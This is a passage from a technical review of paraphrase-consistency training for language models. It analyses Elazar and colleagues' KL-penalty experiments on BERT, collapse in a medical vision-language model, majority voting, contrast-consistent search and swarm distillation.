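The penalty alone gives the last three rows the same score, but the masked-word loss is much lower for the last row, where both wordings give the right answer.

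Elazar and colleagues describe the masked-word term as a regulariser, which keeps training from changing the model too much. They believe it prevents catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses earlier abilities while learning something new. That is plausible, but it may not be the whole explanation. If the term only preserved what BERT had already learned, it should have worked well with Wikipedia text, which was BERT's main source of training text. The patterns may have worked better because they contain the right answers, because they have the same form as the test sentences, or both.

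### Training on three relations and testing on 25

Of the 31 relations with one right answer per subject, the team used three for training, three for validation and 25 for testing. The training relations were the original language of a work, the original network of a programme, and what something is named after. The team chose these three at random from the relations that do not involve locations. Many relations in the collection involve locations, and training on one could have given the model an advantage on others in the test.

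In her doctoral dissertation, *Consistency and Completeness of Knowledge Acquired by Language Models*, Kassner (2025) states that she designed and ran this part of the work. The team used BERT-base rather than a larger model to save computation. Each batch contained eight facts from one relation. They trained for at most three passes through the data, with early stopping, and tried values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for $\lambda$. They kept the version with the highest consistent accuracy on the validation relations, which is sensible because choosing by consistency alone could have favoured a model that gave matching wrong answers.

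Testing on relations left out of training makes the accuracy results easier to interpret, because a model trained on a relation can improve just by learning which answers are common for it. In *UniArk*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by removing the subject from each prompt, leaving sentences like "The official language of [MASK] is [MASK]". The model's top answer was right for 5.2% of facts without any tuning and for 13.1% after ordinary fine-tuning with the right answers. In the experiment by Elazar and colleagues, BERT had no opportunity to learn the common answers for the 25 test relations in this way, so the accuracy gain on those relations needs a different explanation.

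### What each part contributed

Elazar and colleagues compared the full method with three variants, each missing one component. All figures are averages over the 25 test relations. Accuracy is measured on the original LAMA wording, and the last column is accuracy minus consistent accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent accuracy | Right in the original wording but not in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
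| BERT-base, no further training | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% | 18.3% |
| Full method | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% | 14.2% |
| Without the KL penalty | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% | 16.0% |
| Penalty over the full vocabulary | 46.5% | 62.0% | 31.1% | 15.4% |
| Without masked-word training | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| Majority baseline | 24.4% | 100% | 24.4% | 0% |

The full method improved all three of BERT-base's scores and brought it to about the level of a BERT-large model that had no further training. Its accuracy was slightly lower than BERT-large's, but its consistency and consistent accuracy were higher. BERT-large's scores cover all 31 relations, a different set from the one used to test the full method, but BERT-base's own scores differ by no more than 0.3 points between the two sets.

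To see what the KL penalty itself added, the right comparison is with the run that had masked-word training but no penalty:

| Change, in percentage points | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-word training alone, compared with BERT-base | +1.3 | +2.7 | +3.6 |
| Adding the KL penalty | +0.5 | +3.1 | +2.3 |
| Total | +1.8 | +5.8 | +5.9 |

Masked-word training alone accounts for nearly three quarters of the accuracy gain and about 60% of the gain in consistent accuracy. It even accounts for almost half of the gain in consistency, which the penalty directly targets. This is surprising at first, because the masked-word loss does not explicitly reward matching answers, and the training did not include the test relations. One possible explanation is that BERT adapted to short, formulaic statements of fact. Fierro and Søgaard found that BERT is sensitive to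 details as small as a missing full stop, and training on a few hundred or a few thousand similar sentences could make it less so.

Elazar and colleagues attribute the rise in consistent accuracy to the model's improved consistency. This is partly true by definition, because a fact counts only if the model answers correctly for every wording. The last column of the first table separates the two ways the score can rise. For the full method, 1.8 of the 5.9 points come from additional facts that the model gets right in the original wording, and the other 4.1 come from fewer facts that it gets right there but wrong in some other wording. For the KL penalty alone, the split is 0.5 and 1.8 points. So the penalty mainly helped BERT give right answers more reliably across wordings, and did much less to increase how many it got right in the original wording.

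The improvement is also small compared with the 17.2 points of accuracy that BERT-base could have gained by always giving the right answer when at least one wording already produced it. The full method achieved about 10% of that possible gain, and the penalty itself contributed about 3%, or half a point. Even allowing for lucky guesses, there was clearly room for a larger improvement.

#### The penalty without masked-word training

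When the model was trained on the consistency penalty alone, without masked-word training, consistency rose to 80.8%, the highest of any trained model, but accuracy fell by almost 29 points to 16.9%. That is below the majority baseline, which ignores the subject. BERT-base was right under every wording for 27.3% of the test facts, and a model that only chose among BERT-base's existing answers would have kept all of these. Consistent accuracy instead fell to 9.1%, so training must have replaced some of those right answers with wrong ones. This is an example of collapse, in which a model meets the penalty by giving the same answer to different questions, or at least something close to it. The scores alone don't show which answers the model gave.

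This result means that each component's contribution in the second table depends on the other component. Adding the penalty to masked-word training raised accuracy by 0.5 points, but adding it to the original BERT lowered accuracy by 28.7 points. The penalty is useful only with a term that keeps the model's answers from drifting.

#### The penalty over the full vocabulary

Restricting the penalty to candidate answers also made a difference. When the penalty covered the whole vocabulary, accuracy was 46.5%, slightly lower than with no penalty, while consistency was 1.1 points higher and consistent accuracy 0.2 points higher. Most of the penalty's benefit therefore depended on having a list of possible answers for each training relation.

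Some of this may be due to the test, which is also limited to candidate answers and so favors training focused on those candidates over training on the full vocabulary. In real use there is often no candidate list, and the full-vocabulary run may then better show what the penalty can do.

### How firm is the half-point gain?

Elazar and colleagues report that their improvements are statistically significant, with $p$ far below 0.01. However, they compared the full method with the original BERT-base, so the result applies to masked-word training and the penalty together. They report no test against the run without the penalty.

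They used McNemar's test, which looks only at the facts that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If $b$ is the number that only the new model gets right and $c$ the number that only the old model gets right, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The half-point gain from the penalty could fall on either side of this line. Twenty-five relations of average size would contain about 18,000 facts, so half a point corresponds to a net gain of about 90. If the two models differed in correctness on 1,800 facts, the statistic would be 4.5, which is significant. If they differed on 3,600, it would be 2.25, which is not. The published scores do not include the number of differences.

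Even a significant result would leave some doubt, because McNemar's test treats the facts as independent. Facts from one relation share the same patterns and candidate answers, so a single change in the model can affect hundreds of them. An average gain of 0.5 points over 25 relations could come from one relation improving by 12.5 points while the other 24 stayed the same. The gains in consistency and consistent accuracy are harder to explain this way, since a single relation would have to improve by 78 and 58 points, respectively.

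The paper also gives only one result for each variant, from one random choice of three training relations. Neural networks trained twice on the same data usually end up with slightly different scores, and a different choice of relations could matter even more. The paper's standard deviations are large (about 27 points for accuracy), but they measure variation across relations, not across repeated training runs. The full method also had a small advantage because the team could pick the best of three values of $\lambda$, a choice that doesn't exist without the penalty.

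The accuracy figures could understate the benefit, because they cover only the original wording. The penalty pulls the predictions for all wordings towards one another, so it may have helped the other wordings more. The share of facts that BERT got right in the original wording but wrong in others fell from 16.0% to 14.2%, which suggests that it did. When Hagström and colleagues gave Atlas the same passages for every wording, accuracy on the original wording also did not reflect the improvement. But BERT may have lost some facts that it had previously answered correctly only in other wordings. Elazar and colleagues do not report average accuracy over all wordings, which would settle the question.

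The paper concludes that the method improves both the consistency of models and "their ability to extract the correct facts". The results support this for the full method, at least for BERT-base on sentences like those in ParaRel. They provide reasonable evidence that the KL penalty alone raises consistency and consistent accuracy, but only weak evidence that it raises accuracy.

### No gain on paraphrased reading questions

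Elazar and colleagues hoped that a more consistent model would also do better on other tasks. They tested this with SQuAD, a large set of questions whose answers the model has to find in a given passage. After they trained their improved BERT on SQuAD in the usual way, it did about as well as the original BERT on both the ordinary SQuAD questions and a set of paraphrased ones.

SQuAD supplies the passage, so the result does not measure factual recall, but it does limit what one can conclude about consistency in general. If the method had taught BERT that differently worded questions can mean the same thing, BERT should have done somewhat better on the paraphrased questions. Training on SQuAD may have overwritten the effect, since it involves far more text than three relations and has no term to preserve consistency. The effect may also have been specific to fill-in-the-blank sentences from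 the beginning. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Elazar and colleagues say that more research is needed to show benefits for other tasks.

### The closest thing to a replication

There seems to be no direct replication, which would repeat the runs with and without the penalty, using several random starting points and different training relations. The closest study is an experiment in *P-Adapters* (Newman, Choubey and Rajani, 2021), which also used LAMA facts and ParaRel patterns.

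Newman and colleagues leave BERT's own parameters unchanged and add a P-Adapter, a small network placed just after BERT's first layer, where the model converts each word of the prompt into a list of numbers. The adapter modifies these numbers, or adds to them, so that the rest of BERT is more likely to produce the right answer. They trained it on prompts paired with right answers. They had about 81 templates per relation, taken from LAMA, LPAQA and ParaRel and expanded with automatic word substitutions, and kept half of them for testing.

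The main version of this training has no consistency penalty, but with one type of adapter it raised BERT-base's consistency on the unseen templates from 13.3% to 61.3%, and its accuracy across all of them from 15.7% to 41.5%. The starting scores are much lower than those on ParaRel, partly because the model had to choose from its entire vocabulary. Adding an explicit consistency term to the loss raised consistency by a further 5% on average. The penalty's gain was modest in both experiments. In the 2021 experiment it was slightly larger than the gain from masked-word training alone, but here it was far smaller than the gain from training on correct answers.

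Newman and colleagues' experiment differs in two important ways. First, they trained and tested on the same 41 relations, though with different facts, so their adapter could learn which answers are common. When they tested it on facts chosen so that every answer appeared equally often, accuracy was only 19.3%, although consistency was still 58.8%. Second, they kept BERT frozen, which limits how much existing knowledge training can damage. They suggest this as one reason for their success, and cite the work of Elazar and colleagues as evidence that further training on facts can lower accuracy. But in that work, accuracy fell only in the run without masked-word training, and rose slightly in the other three.

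Yang and colleagues describe the 2021 work differently, as an attempt to improve consistency without trying to optimise accuracy. That description fits the KL penalty, whose formula does not include the right answer, but it leaves out the rest of the method. The masked-word text probably contained right answers, and Elazar and colleagues selected the final model by consistent accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also built ParaTrex, a resource that could support a stricter replication. They considered ParaRel too small and its wording too uniform, so they used GPT-3.5 to write paraphrases for 40 of LAMA's relations and removed unsuitable ones by hand. ParaTrex has 1,526 patterns, about 38 per relation, including some of no more than seven words and others of more than 15. Eleven people judged a sample and accepted 92% of its paraphrases as correct. Training BERT with the penalty on ParaRel's short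 patterns and testing it on ParaTrex's longer ones would show whether it had become less sensitive to wording in general or only to the kinds of rewording in its training data.

In her dissertation, Kassner later described a system that stores a model's earlier answers in an external memory, rather than training the model to give consistent answers. The model can use related stored answers when it receives a new question, which lets it improve over time without retraining.

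## Why agreement can settle on a wrong answer

When Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base on the consistency penalty alone, its accuracy fell below that of a baseline that ignores the subject. The penalty allows this because it compares the model's predictions only with one another. The answer that the paraphrases end up sharing depends on what the model predicted before training and on the other terms in the loss.

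### Many ways to reach zero

The consistency penalty is zero whenever the model makes the same prediction for all wordings of each fact. Those predictions could be the right answers, popular misconceptions, or the same answer for every fact. For 1,000 facts with 20 candidate answers each, there are $20^{1000}$ ways to choose one answer per fact. Any of them can bring the penalty to zero, but only one gets every fact right.

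Gradient descent starts from the model's existing predictions and takes small steps, so consistency training will often make the answers to different paraphrases agree in a way that stays close to those predictions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for training that rewards a model for giving its own majority answer. The probability of the answer that was most likely at the start approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right.

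### Two kinds of average

We can see which answer the starting point favours by holding the original predictions $P_1, \dots, P_n$ fixed and finding the single distribution $R$ closest to all of them. $R$ depends on the direction of the KL divergence used to measure closeness.

For $\mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, R)$, let $M$ be the arithmetic mean of the predictions. Splitting $\log \frac{P_i}{R}$ into $\log \frac{P_i}{M} + \log \frac{M}{R}$ gives

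$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, R) = \mathrm{KL}(M \,\|\, R) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, M)$$

The last sum does not contain $R$, and $\mathrm{KL}(M \,\|\, R)$ is zero only when $R = M$, so the best shared prediction is the arithmetic mean, $M$. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) proves this identity to explain swarm distillation, a 2022 method that uses the prediction for each wording as a fixed target for the others.

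For $\mathrm{KL}(R \,\|\, P_i)$, the answer is the geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$G(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(a)^{1/n}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \prod_i P_i(b)^{1/n}$$

Substituting $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log P_i(a) = \log G(a) + \log Z$ into the average divergence gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(R \,\|\, P_i) = \mathrm{KL}(R \,\|\, G) - \log Z$$

which is smallest when $R = G$.

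The two means can favour different answers. Suppose a question has two candidates, A and B, and three wordings:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First wording | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Second wording | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Third wording | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Normalised geometric mean | 0.35 | 0.65 |

A majority vote and the arithmetic mean both put A first, but the geometric mean puts B first. In an arithmetic mean, one wording out of three can never lower A by more than a third, so A would keep more than half the probability even if the third wording gave it none. In a geometric mean, one wording can outweigh the other two, and with these numbers it does so whenever it gives A less than 1/17, or about 6%. Elazar and colleagues' penalty adds both directions, and the shared distribution that minimises this sum gives A about 44%, so B comes first there too.

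Neither mean is better in general. The geometric mean works better when the model is nearly certain of B because the third wording brings out a detail it has stored. But if the third wording is just odd, the geometric mean lets one bad prediction outweigh two reasonable ones.

In real training, all the predictions change at once and share parameters, so the two means are only a guide. They apply more directly when the loss also penalises departures from the model's original predictions. If all wordings must then give the same prediction, the one with the smallest penalty is one of the two means, depending on the direction of the divergence used in the penalty.

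Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, provide some evidence that the choice of target matters, though they studied classification, not factual recall. They trained six guard models, which judge whether another model's reply is safe, to give the same score to paraphrases of a reply. With the arithmetic mean as the target, few borderline replies changed label when reworded, but largely because training pushed scores towards "safe". Accuracy fell by about 1% relative to the original models. Pinneri and Louizos then tried a target closer to the main cluster of scores, with a slight bias towards "unsafe". More borderline replies changed label than with the mean, but accuracy rose by a relative 2–3%.

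### Ten facts in five wordings

Voting can make a model perfectly consistent but less accurate. In an invented example, a model answers ten factual questions, each worded five ways, and training then replaces all five answers to each question with the most common one.

| Facts | Right answers per fact | Wrong answers | Right before (of 50) | Right after (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 of 5 | None | 20 | 20 |
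| 2 | 4 of 5 | One | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | The same one three times | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 of 5 | The same one five times | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 32 (64%) | 30 (60%) |

Consistency rises from 80% to 100%, while average accuracy falls from 64% to 60%. Consistent accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, because the model now gets the two facts in the second row right under every wording. Reporting only consistency and consistent accuracy would make this training look like a success. But the model no longer gives the right answers for the two facts in the third row, which it previously got right under two wordings.

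If the model instead gets those two facts right in three wordings, average accuracy rises from 68% to 80%, and consistency rises as much as before.

Voting picks the right answer if it is more common than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. A wrong answer can win if the model repeats it across wordings. If the model gets a fact right in a share $\theta$ of the wordings, voting raises its accuracy on that fact by $1-\theta$ when the right answer is the most common, and lowers it by $\theta$ when it isn't. Suppose the model gets each of the two facts in the third row right in two wordings and gives three different wrong answers in the others. The right answer then has two votes and each wrong answer has one, so average accuracy rises from 64% to 80%.

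Hejabi and colleagues base their method on earlier findings that wrong answers tend to vary across wordings. However, six of their 11 datasets have only two possible answers, so every wrong answer to a given question is the same. Factual questions usually have many possible answers, so errors can vary more, but a common wrong association can still lead the model to repeat the same one. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, illustrate this with a model that answers "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German when the right answer is Rabat.

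Voting can also fail without paraphrases, when a model answers the same prompt many times. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested this with two small models on 198 difficult science questions. Voting did worse than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. These questions require reasoning as well as knowledge, so the figures don't show how often voting would fail on simple facts.

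### Collapse in a medical model

Voting treats each question separately, but training on the penalty can also lead to collapse, where the model gives the same answer to different questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) describe a clear case in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They trained MedGemma-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions about medical images. The answers depend on the chest X-ray in the prompt, so the study does not test factual recall. But its penalty, computed over "Yes" and "No", is half the two-way KL sum that Elazar and colleagues used.

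With this penalty alone, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question after one pass through the training data. Accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%, the share of questions where "Yes" was right. Sadanandan and Behzadan had expected agreement across paraphrases to lead the model to the correct answers.

This outcome is easy to reach because one shift that applies to every question can remove most of the penalty without making the model any better at recognising paraphrases. Let the margin be the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to that of "No". Suppose it is +0.5 under one wording and −0.5 under another, so that the probability of "Yes" is 62% under the first and 38% under the second. The KL divergences in the two directions then add up to 0.24. If training adds 5 to every margin, the gap between the two margins stays the same, but the probabilities become 99.6% and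 98.9% and the sum falls to 0.007. Subtracting 5 from every margin would reduce the sum by the same amount.

Collapse can also happen outside yes/no questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a generative model that was trained on its own majority answers and then answered "0" to different science problems, even when its written reasoning had reached the right result.

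#### Adding the right answers

Sadanandan and Behzadan prevented the collapse by adding a second term to the loss, which rewards the right answer under both wordings. They trained the model on 500 pairs of questions from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays, and also tested it on PadChest, a Spanish collection not used in training. They used LoRA adapters, small sets of added parameters that leave the original network unchanged. A "flip" is a change in the model's answer when a question is reworded.

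| Test set | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, 158 questions | Flips | 14.6% | 4.4% |
| | Accuracy | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| | Average difference in margin | 1.63 | 0.33 |
| PadChest, 250 questions | Flips | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| | Accuracy | 66.4% | 69.4% |
| | Average difference in margin | 1.08 | 0.35 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the fall in flips was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the fall in accuracy, a difference of only three questions, was not (p = 0.66). Sadanandan and Behzadan give no significance test for the rise in accuracy on PadChest, but the test they used for MIMIC-CXR would give a z-score of about 0.7, well short of significance. The model therefore became more consistent, with no clear change in accuracy. The results don't show how much the KL penalty contributed, because no model was trained on the right answers alone.

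In preliminary experiments, a higher weight on the added term reduced the gain in consistency, while a lower weight risked partial collapse.

#### Where in the network to train

Sadanandan and Behzadan placed their adapters in layers 15 to 19 because they had found a feature in layer 17 that was active for questions about whether a condition was present, but not for questions about ruling it out. In one example, "Is there pleural effusion?" had a margin of 8.75 and "Is pleural fluid present?" had −0.625. Undoing the feature's change raised the second margin to 2.0, recovering 28% of the gap and restoring the answer "Yes". Doing the same with randomly chosen features recovered 8% on average.

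But adapters in earlier layers reduced the margin differences more. The comparison used 355 validation questions, and none of the trained versions had any flips left.

| Layers with adapters | Average difference in margin | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | – |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 | 86% |
| 5 to 9, chosen at random | 0.30 | 84% |
| 0 to 33 (all) | 0.34 | 82% |
| 15 to 19 | 0.38 | 80% |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 | 63% |

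Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that early layers work better because training there can prevent differences between wordings rather than correct them later. That is plausible, but they do not report accuracy for this comparison. Halving all of a model's margins would also halve the differences between them without changing any answers.

#### Answers that do not depend on the image

A model can become less sensitive to the question without giving one answer to everything. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, removed the image from each prompt and checked whether the answer changed. They describe the training in this follow-up as minimising the KL divergence and mention no loss term for right answers. The table shows the results for MedGemma on 861 PadChest questions, 81% of which had the answer "Yes". In the table, a question counts as a flip if any of its paraphrases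 changed the answer.

| Version | Flips | Same answer without the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.7% | 42.9% | 42.3% |
| Adapters in layers 15 to 19 | 43.6% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Adapters in all layers | 23.8% | 78.5% | 41.5% |

Training adapters in all layers removed most of the flips but slightly lowered accuracy. Training them in five layers raised accuracy by 29 points, although always answering "Yes" would have scored higher, at 81%.

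The paper's main measure is the share of answers that are both consistent and unchanged without the image. On MIMIC-CXR, it rose from 25.5% before training to 78.6% after training with adapters in all layers. Part of this increase occurred simply because training made answers more consistent, and only consistent answers count. The share of all answers that stayed the same without the image rose less, from 55% to 81%. A yes/no answer may stay the same by chance, so these figures are upper limits on how often the model ignored the image.

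LLaVA-Rad, another radiology model, was an exception. After consistency training, the share of its PadChest answers that stayed the same without the image fell from 99% to 65%, but its flip rate rose from 1.5% to 25.4%. Its low flip rate before training probably came from answering most questions without using the image. *PSF-Med* (2026), which introduced the paraphrases in these studies, also warns that a low flip rate can come from relying on patterns in the question text.

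The equivalent check for factual recall is to remove the subject from the question, as Yang and colleagues did with BERT.

### What different anchor terms prevent

An anchor term is any additional loss term that ties the model to correct answers, to text or to its earlier behaviour. The main kinds prevent different failures.

| Anchor term | Does it discourage one answer to everything? | Does it discourage a shared wrong answer? |
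|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Yes | Yes, for the facts in the training data |
| Training on text | Usually | Only if the text supports the right answer |
| Original predictions | Yes, if they varied between questions | No, if the model already preferred it |
| Pseudo-labels | Yes, while they vary between questions | No, it can reinforce it |
| Confidence alone | No | No |

Training on right answers gives the strongest protection against settling on a wrong one, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the consistency penalty caused any gain in accuracy. The masked-word training in Elazar and colleagues' experiment probably protected the model in two ways, because it used text and that text likely stated the right answers.

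Penalizing a model for departing from its original predictions doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Such a penalty would have discouraged MedGemma's collapse, since the model answered "No" to many questions before training. But if a model starts with the same misconception under every wording, both this penalty and the consistency penalty are already zero.

Pseudo-labels also come from the model, so their value depends on when the researcher collects them. Labels taken once from the original model stay fixed, but labels updated during training can drift with the model, and they no longer prevent collapse if they all become the same answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that agreement among a model's own answers provides "no independent guarantee of correctness".

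### The dispute over contrast-consistent search

Researchers have had a similar argument about whether consistency can identify what a model knows. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal representations. The model reads each yes/no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Its loss for one question is

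$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always setting both to 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Neither term depends on which answer is right.

Burns and colleagues argued that truth satisfies these conditions and that few other features in a language model are likely to. On average over five models, their probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one answer. The probe's accuracy also varied about half as much between prompts. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe still reached 83.8%. Many of the ten datasets tested skills such as recognising the sentiment of a review, so these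 results are only limited evidence about factual recall.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of a question, not only whether it is true. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If the probe sets $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$, both terms of the loss are zero. The property could be whether the question ends with a particular word.

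They then tested what a probe learns in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews and trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on review sentiment fell to chance (50%), while many probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic test, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

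Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows which solutions the loss allows but not which one training will reach. In their experiments, the probes learned whichever feature was most prominent in the representations. A standard statistical method that ignores consistency made similar predictions, which suggests that the consistency condition contributed little.

Adding more conditions may not solve the problem. Burns has suggested that only a few features in a model will resemble truth, so researchers could check each of them. But Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different people and groups believe. Those beliefs can be consistent even when they are false. Someone who thinks Marrakesh is the capital of Morocco will say so in any wording, and will also deny that Rabat is.

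Methods that train on consistency can still work well. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one in which a model labels a set of questions, a program resolves contradictions between the labels, and the model trains on the result. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this and similar methods have matched training on correct answers. It attributes their success to the pretrained model, which is a good starting point because it was trained on a very large sample of text. If so, the correct answers come from the pretrained model and not from the consistency condition, which is compatible with Farquhar and colleagues' criticism.

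### Losing disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between wordings can reveal that a model doesn't know the answer, and this signal is lost if the model gives the same answer to every wording. BERT-large was less consistent on facts it never got right than on facts it got right at least once. *Consistency Calibration* (2024) measured a classifier's confidence by its agreement across slightly altered inputs, and found that this matched its accuracy better than the classifier's original probabilities did.

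In the ten-fact example, suppose a user accepts only answers that are the same in all five wordings. Before training, the user accepts six answers, of which four are right. After training, the user accepts all ten, of which six are right, so the number of wrong answers accepted doubles from two to four. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model trained on its own majority answers to mathematics problems. Agreement rose much faster than it did under training on right answers, but accuracy did not rise to match.

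Disagreement between wordings is a sign that the model is unsure, and its probabilities could still reflect that after training. Suppose a model is almost certain of the right answer under two wordings of a question and almost certain of the same wrong answer under the other three. If training moves every wording to the arithmetic mean of the five distributions, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of about 60%, which still reflects its uncertainty. If training uses the majority answer as a label, it pushes that probability towards 100% and removes the sign of uncertainty.

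To test whether this happens in practice, researchers can measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. No one seems to have published measurements of it after paraphrase-consistency training on factual recall. Hejabi and colleagues say they did not evaluate calibration.

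The closest figures come from Pinneri and Louizos's guard models:

| Model | Before training | Arithmetic mean as target | Their adjusted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard, 1 billion parameters | 0.283 | 0.262 | 0.185 |
| LLaMA Guard, 8 billion | 0.256 | 0.229 | 0.183 |
| Granite Guardian, 2 billion | 0.047 | 0.137 | 0.089 |
| Granite Guardian, 8 billion | 0.087 | 0.101 | 0.127 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 0.483 | 0.444 | 0.423 |
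| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.483 | 0.464 | 0.444 |
| Average | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.242 |

With the adjusted target, the average error fell by about 11%, but error rose for both Granite models, which were initially the best calibrated. With the arithmetic mean, the average error did not change.

Even a low calibration error would not show that the warning had survived. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that, across all the models tested on chest X-rays from PadChest, answers that stayed the same both under rewording and without the image had higher average confidence than answers that changed in both cases. A filter based on confidence would therefore tend to let through answers that did not depend on the X-ray.

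## Training without labels towards the model's majority answer

Right answers are expensive to collect, so some researchers have tried to make models consistent using only the models' own answers. Swarm distillation (2022) and Flip-Flop Consistency (2025) do this across reworded prompts, and both have raised accuracy on some datasets. But their developers tested them on classification tasks, in which the model picks one of a few labels or endings. The prompt usually contains most of the information needed for these tasks, so the tests do not measure factual recall.

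### Swarm distillation

Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, wanted to improve a model on tasks for which they had questions but no answers. For each task they had between 4 and 15 templates, which put the same question to the model in different words. A training step takes one question $x$ and two random templates, $i$ and $j$. The model answers under template $i$, and training then makes that answer more probable under template $j$. The loss is

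$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \hat q(y \mid x,\, i)}\big[\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x, j)\big]$$

where $\hat y$ is a label drawn from the model's prediction $\hat q$ under template $i$. Gradient descent treats $\hat q$ as fixed and changes only the prediction under template $j$. Over many steps, every template supplies targets for the others and learns from them.

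Elazar and colleagues used masked-word training, which Zhou and colleagues describe as supervised, as an anchor term in the loss. Swarm distillation has no such term, so nothing in its loss prevents collapse. To guard against collapse, Zhou and colleagues trained only LoRA adapters, which added about 1.7 million parameters to a 3-billion-parameter model. They also needed a rule, not based on correct answers, for stopping training before a collapse.

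Their rule uses Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Let $\bar P$ be the share of template pairs that give the same label, and $q_j$ the share of all predictions that are label $j$. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}, \qquad \bar P_e = \sum_j q_j^2$$

where $\bar P_e$ is the agreement that random guessing in the same proportions would produce. If a model uses "yes" and "no" equally often and 80% of pairs agree, kappa is 0.6. If the model drifts towards "yes" and gives it 95% of the time, agreement may rise to 95%, but chance agreement rises to 90.5% and kappa falls to 0.47. Zhou and colleagues kept the saved version of the model after which kappa only fell. Without either safeguard, accuracy fell on all 11 datasets.

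### Results on T0, and the failure on WSC

Zhou and colleagues used T0, a generative model that had learned many tasks from prompts, but not the ones in this test. The test tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, choosing the ending of a story, working out what a pronoun refers to, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For the main accuracy figure, they averaged the model's predictions over all templates before picking a label. This accuracy rose on nine of the 11 datasets for the 3-billion-parameter T0 and on all four datasets they tried with the 11-billion-parameter version.

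The table shows results for the smaller model on seven datasets. In self-distillation, the control, the model trains on each template using only its own answers to that template, so no information passes between wordings.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Self-distillation | Swarm distillation | Kappa before | Kappa after swarm distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 64.6% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 0.64 | 0.66 |
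| COPA | 78.0% | 82.3% | 82.7% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| HellaSwag | 27.8% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| ANLI R1 | 34.6% | 36.1% | 38.4% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| ANLI R2 | 33.7% | 35.3% | 37.9% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| WiC | 50.3% | 50.3% | 55.4% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| WSC | 69.2% | 69.2% | 58.3% | 0.26 | 0.46 |

Most of the gain on COPA and HellaSwag also appeared in the control, so that part did not depend on comparing wordings. Almost all of the gain on RTE did depend on comparing wordings, but that result may be too favourable because Zhou and colleagues tuned their training settings on the same labelled RTE validation questions on which they report accuracy.

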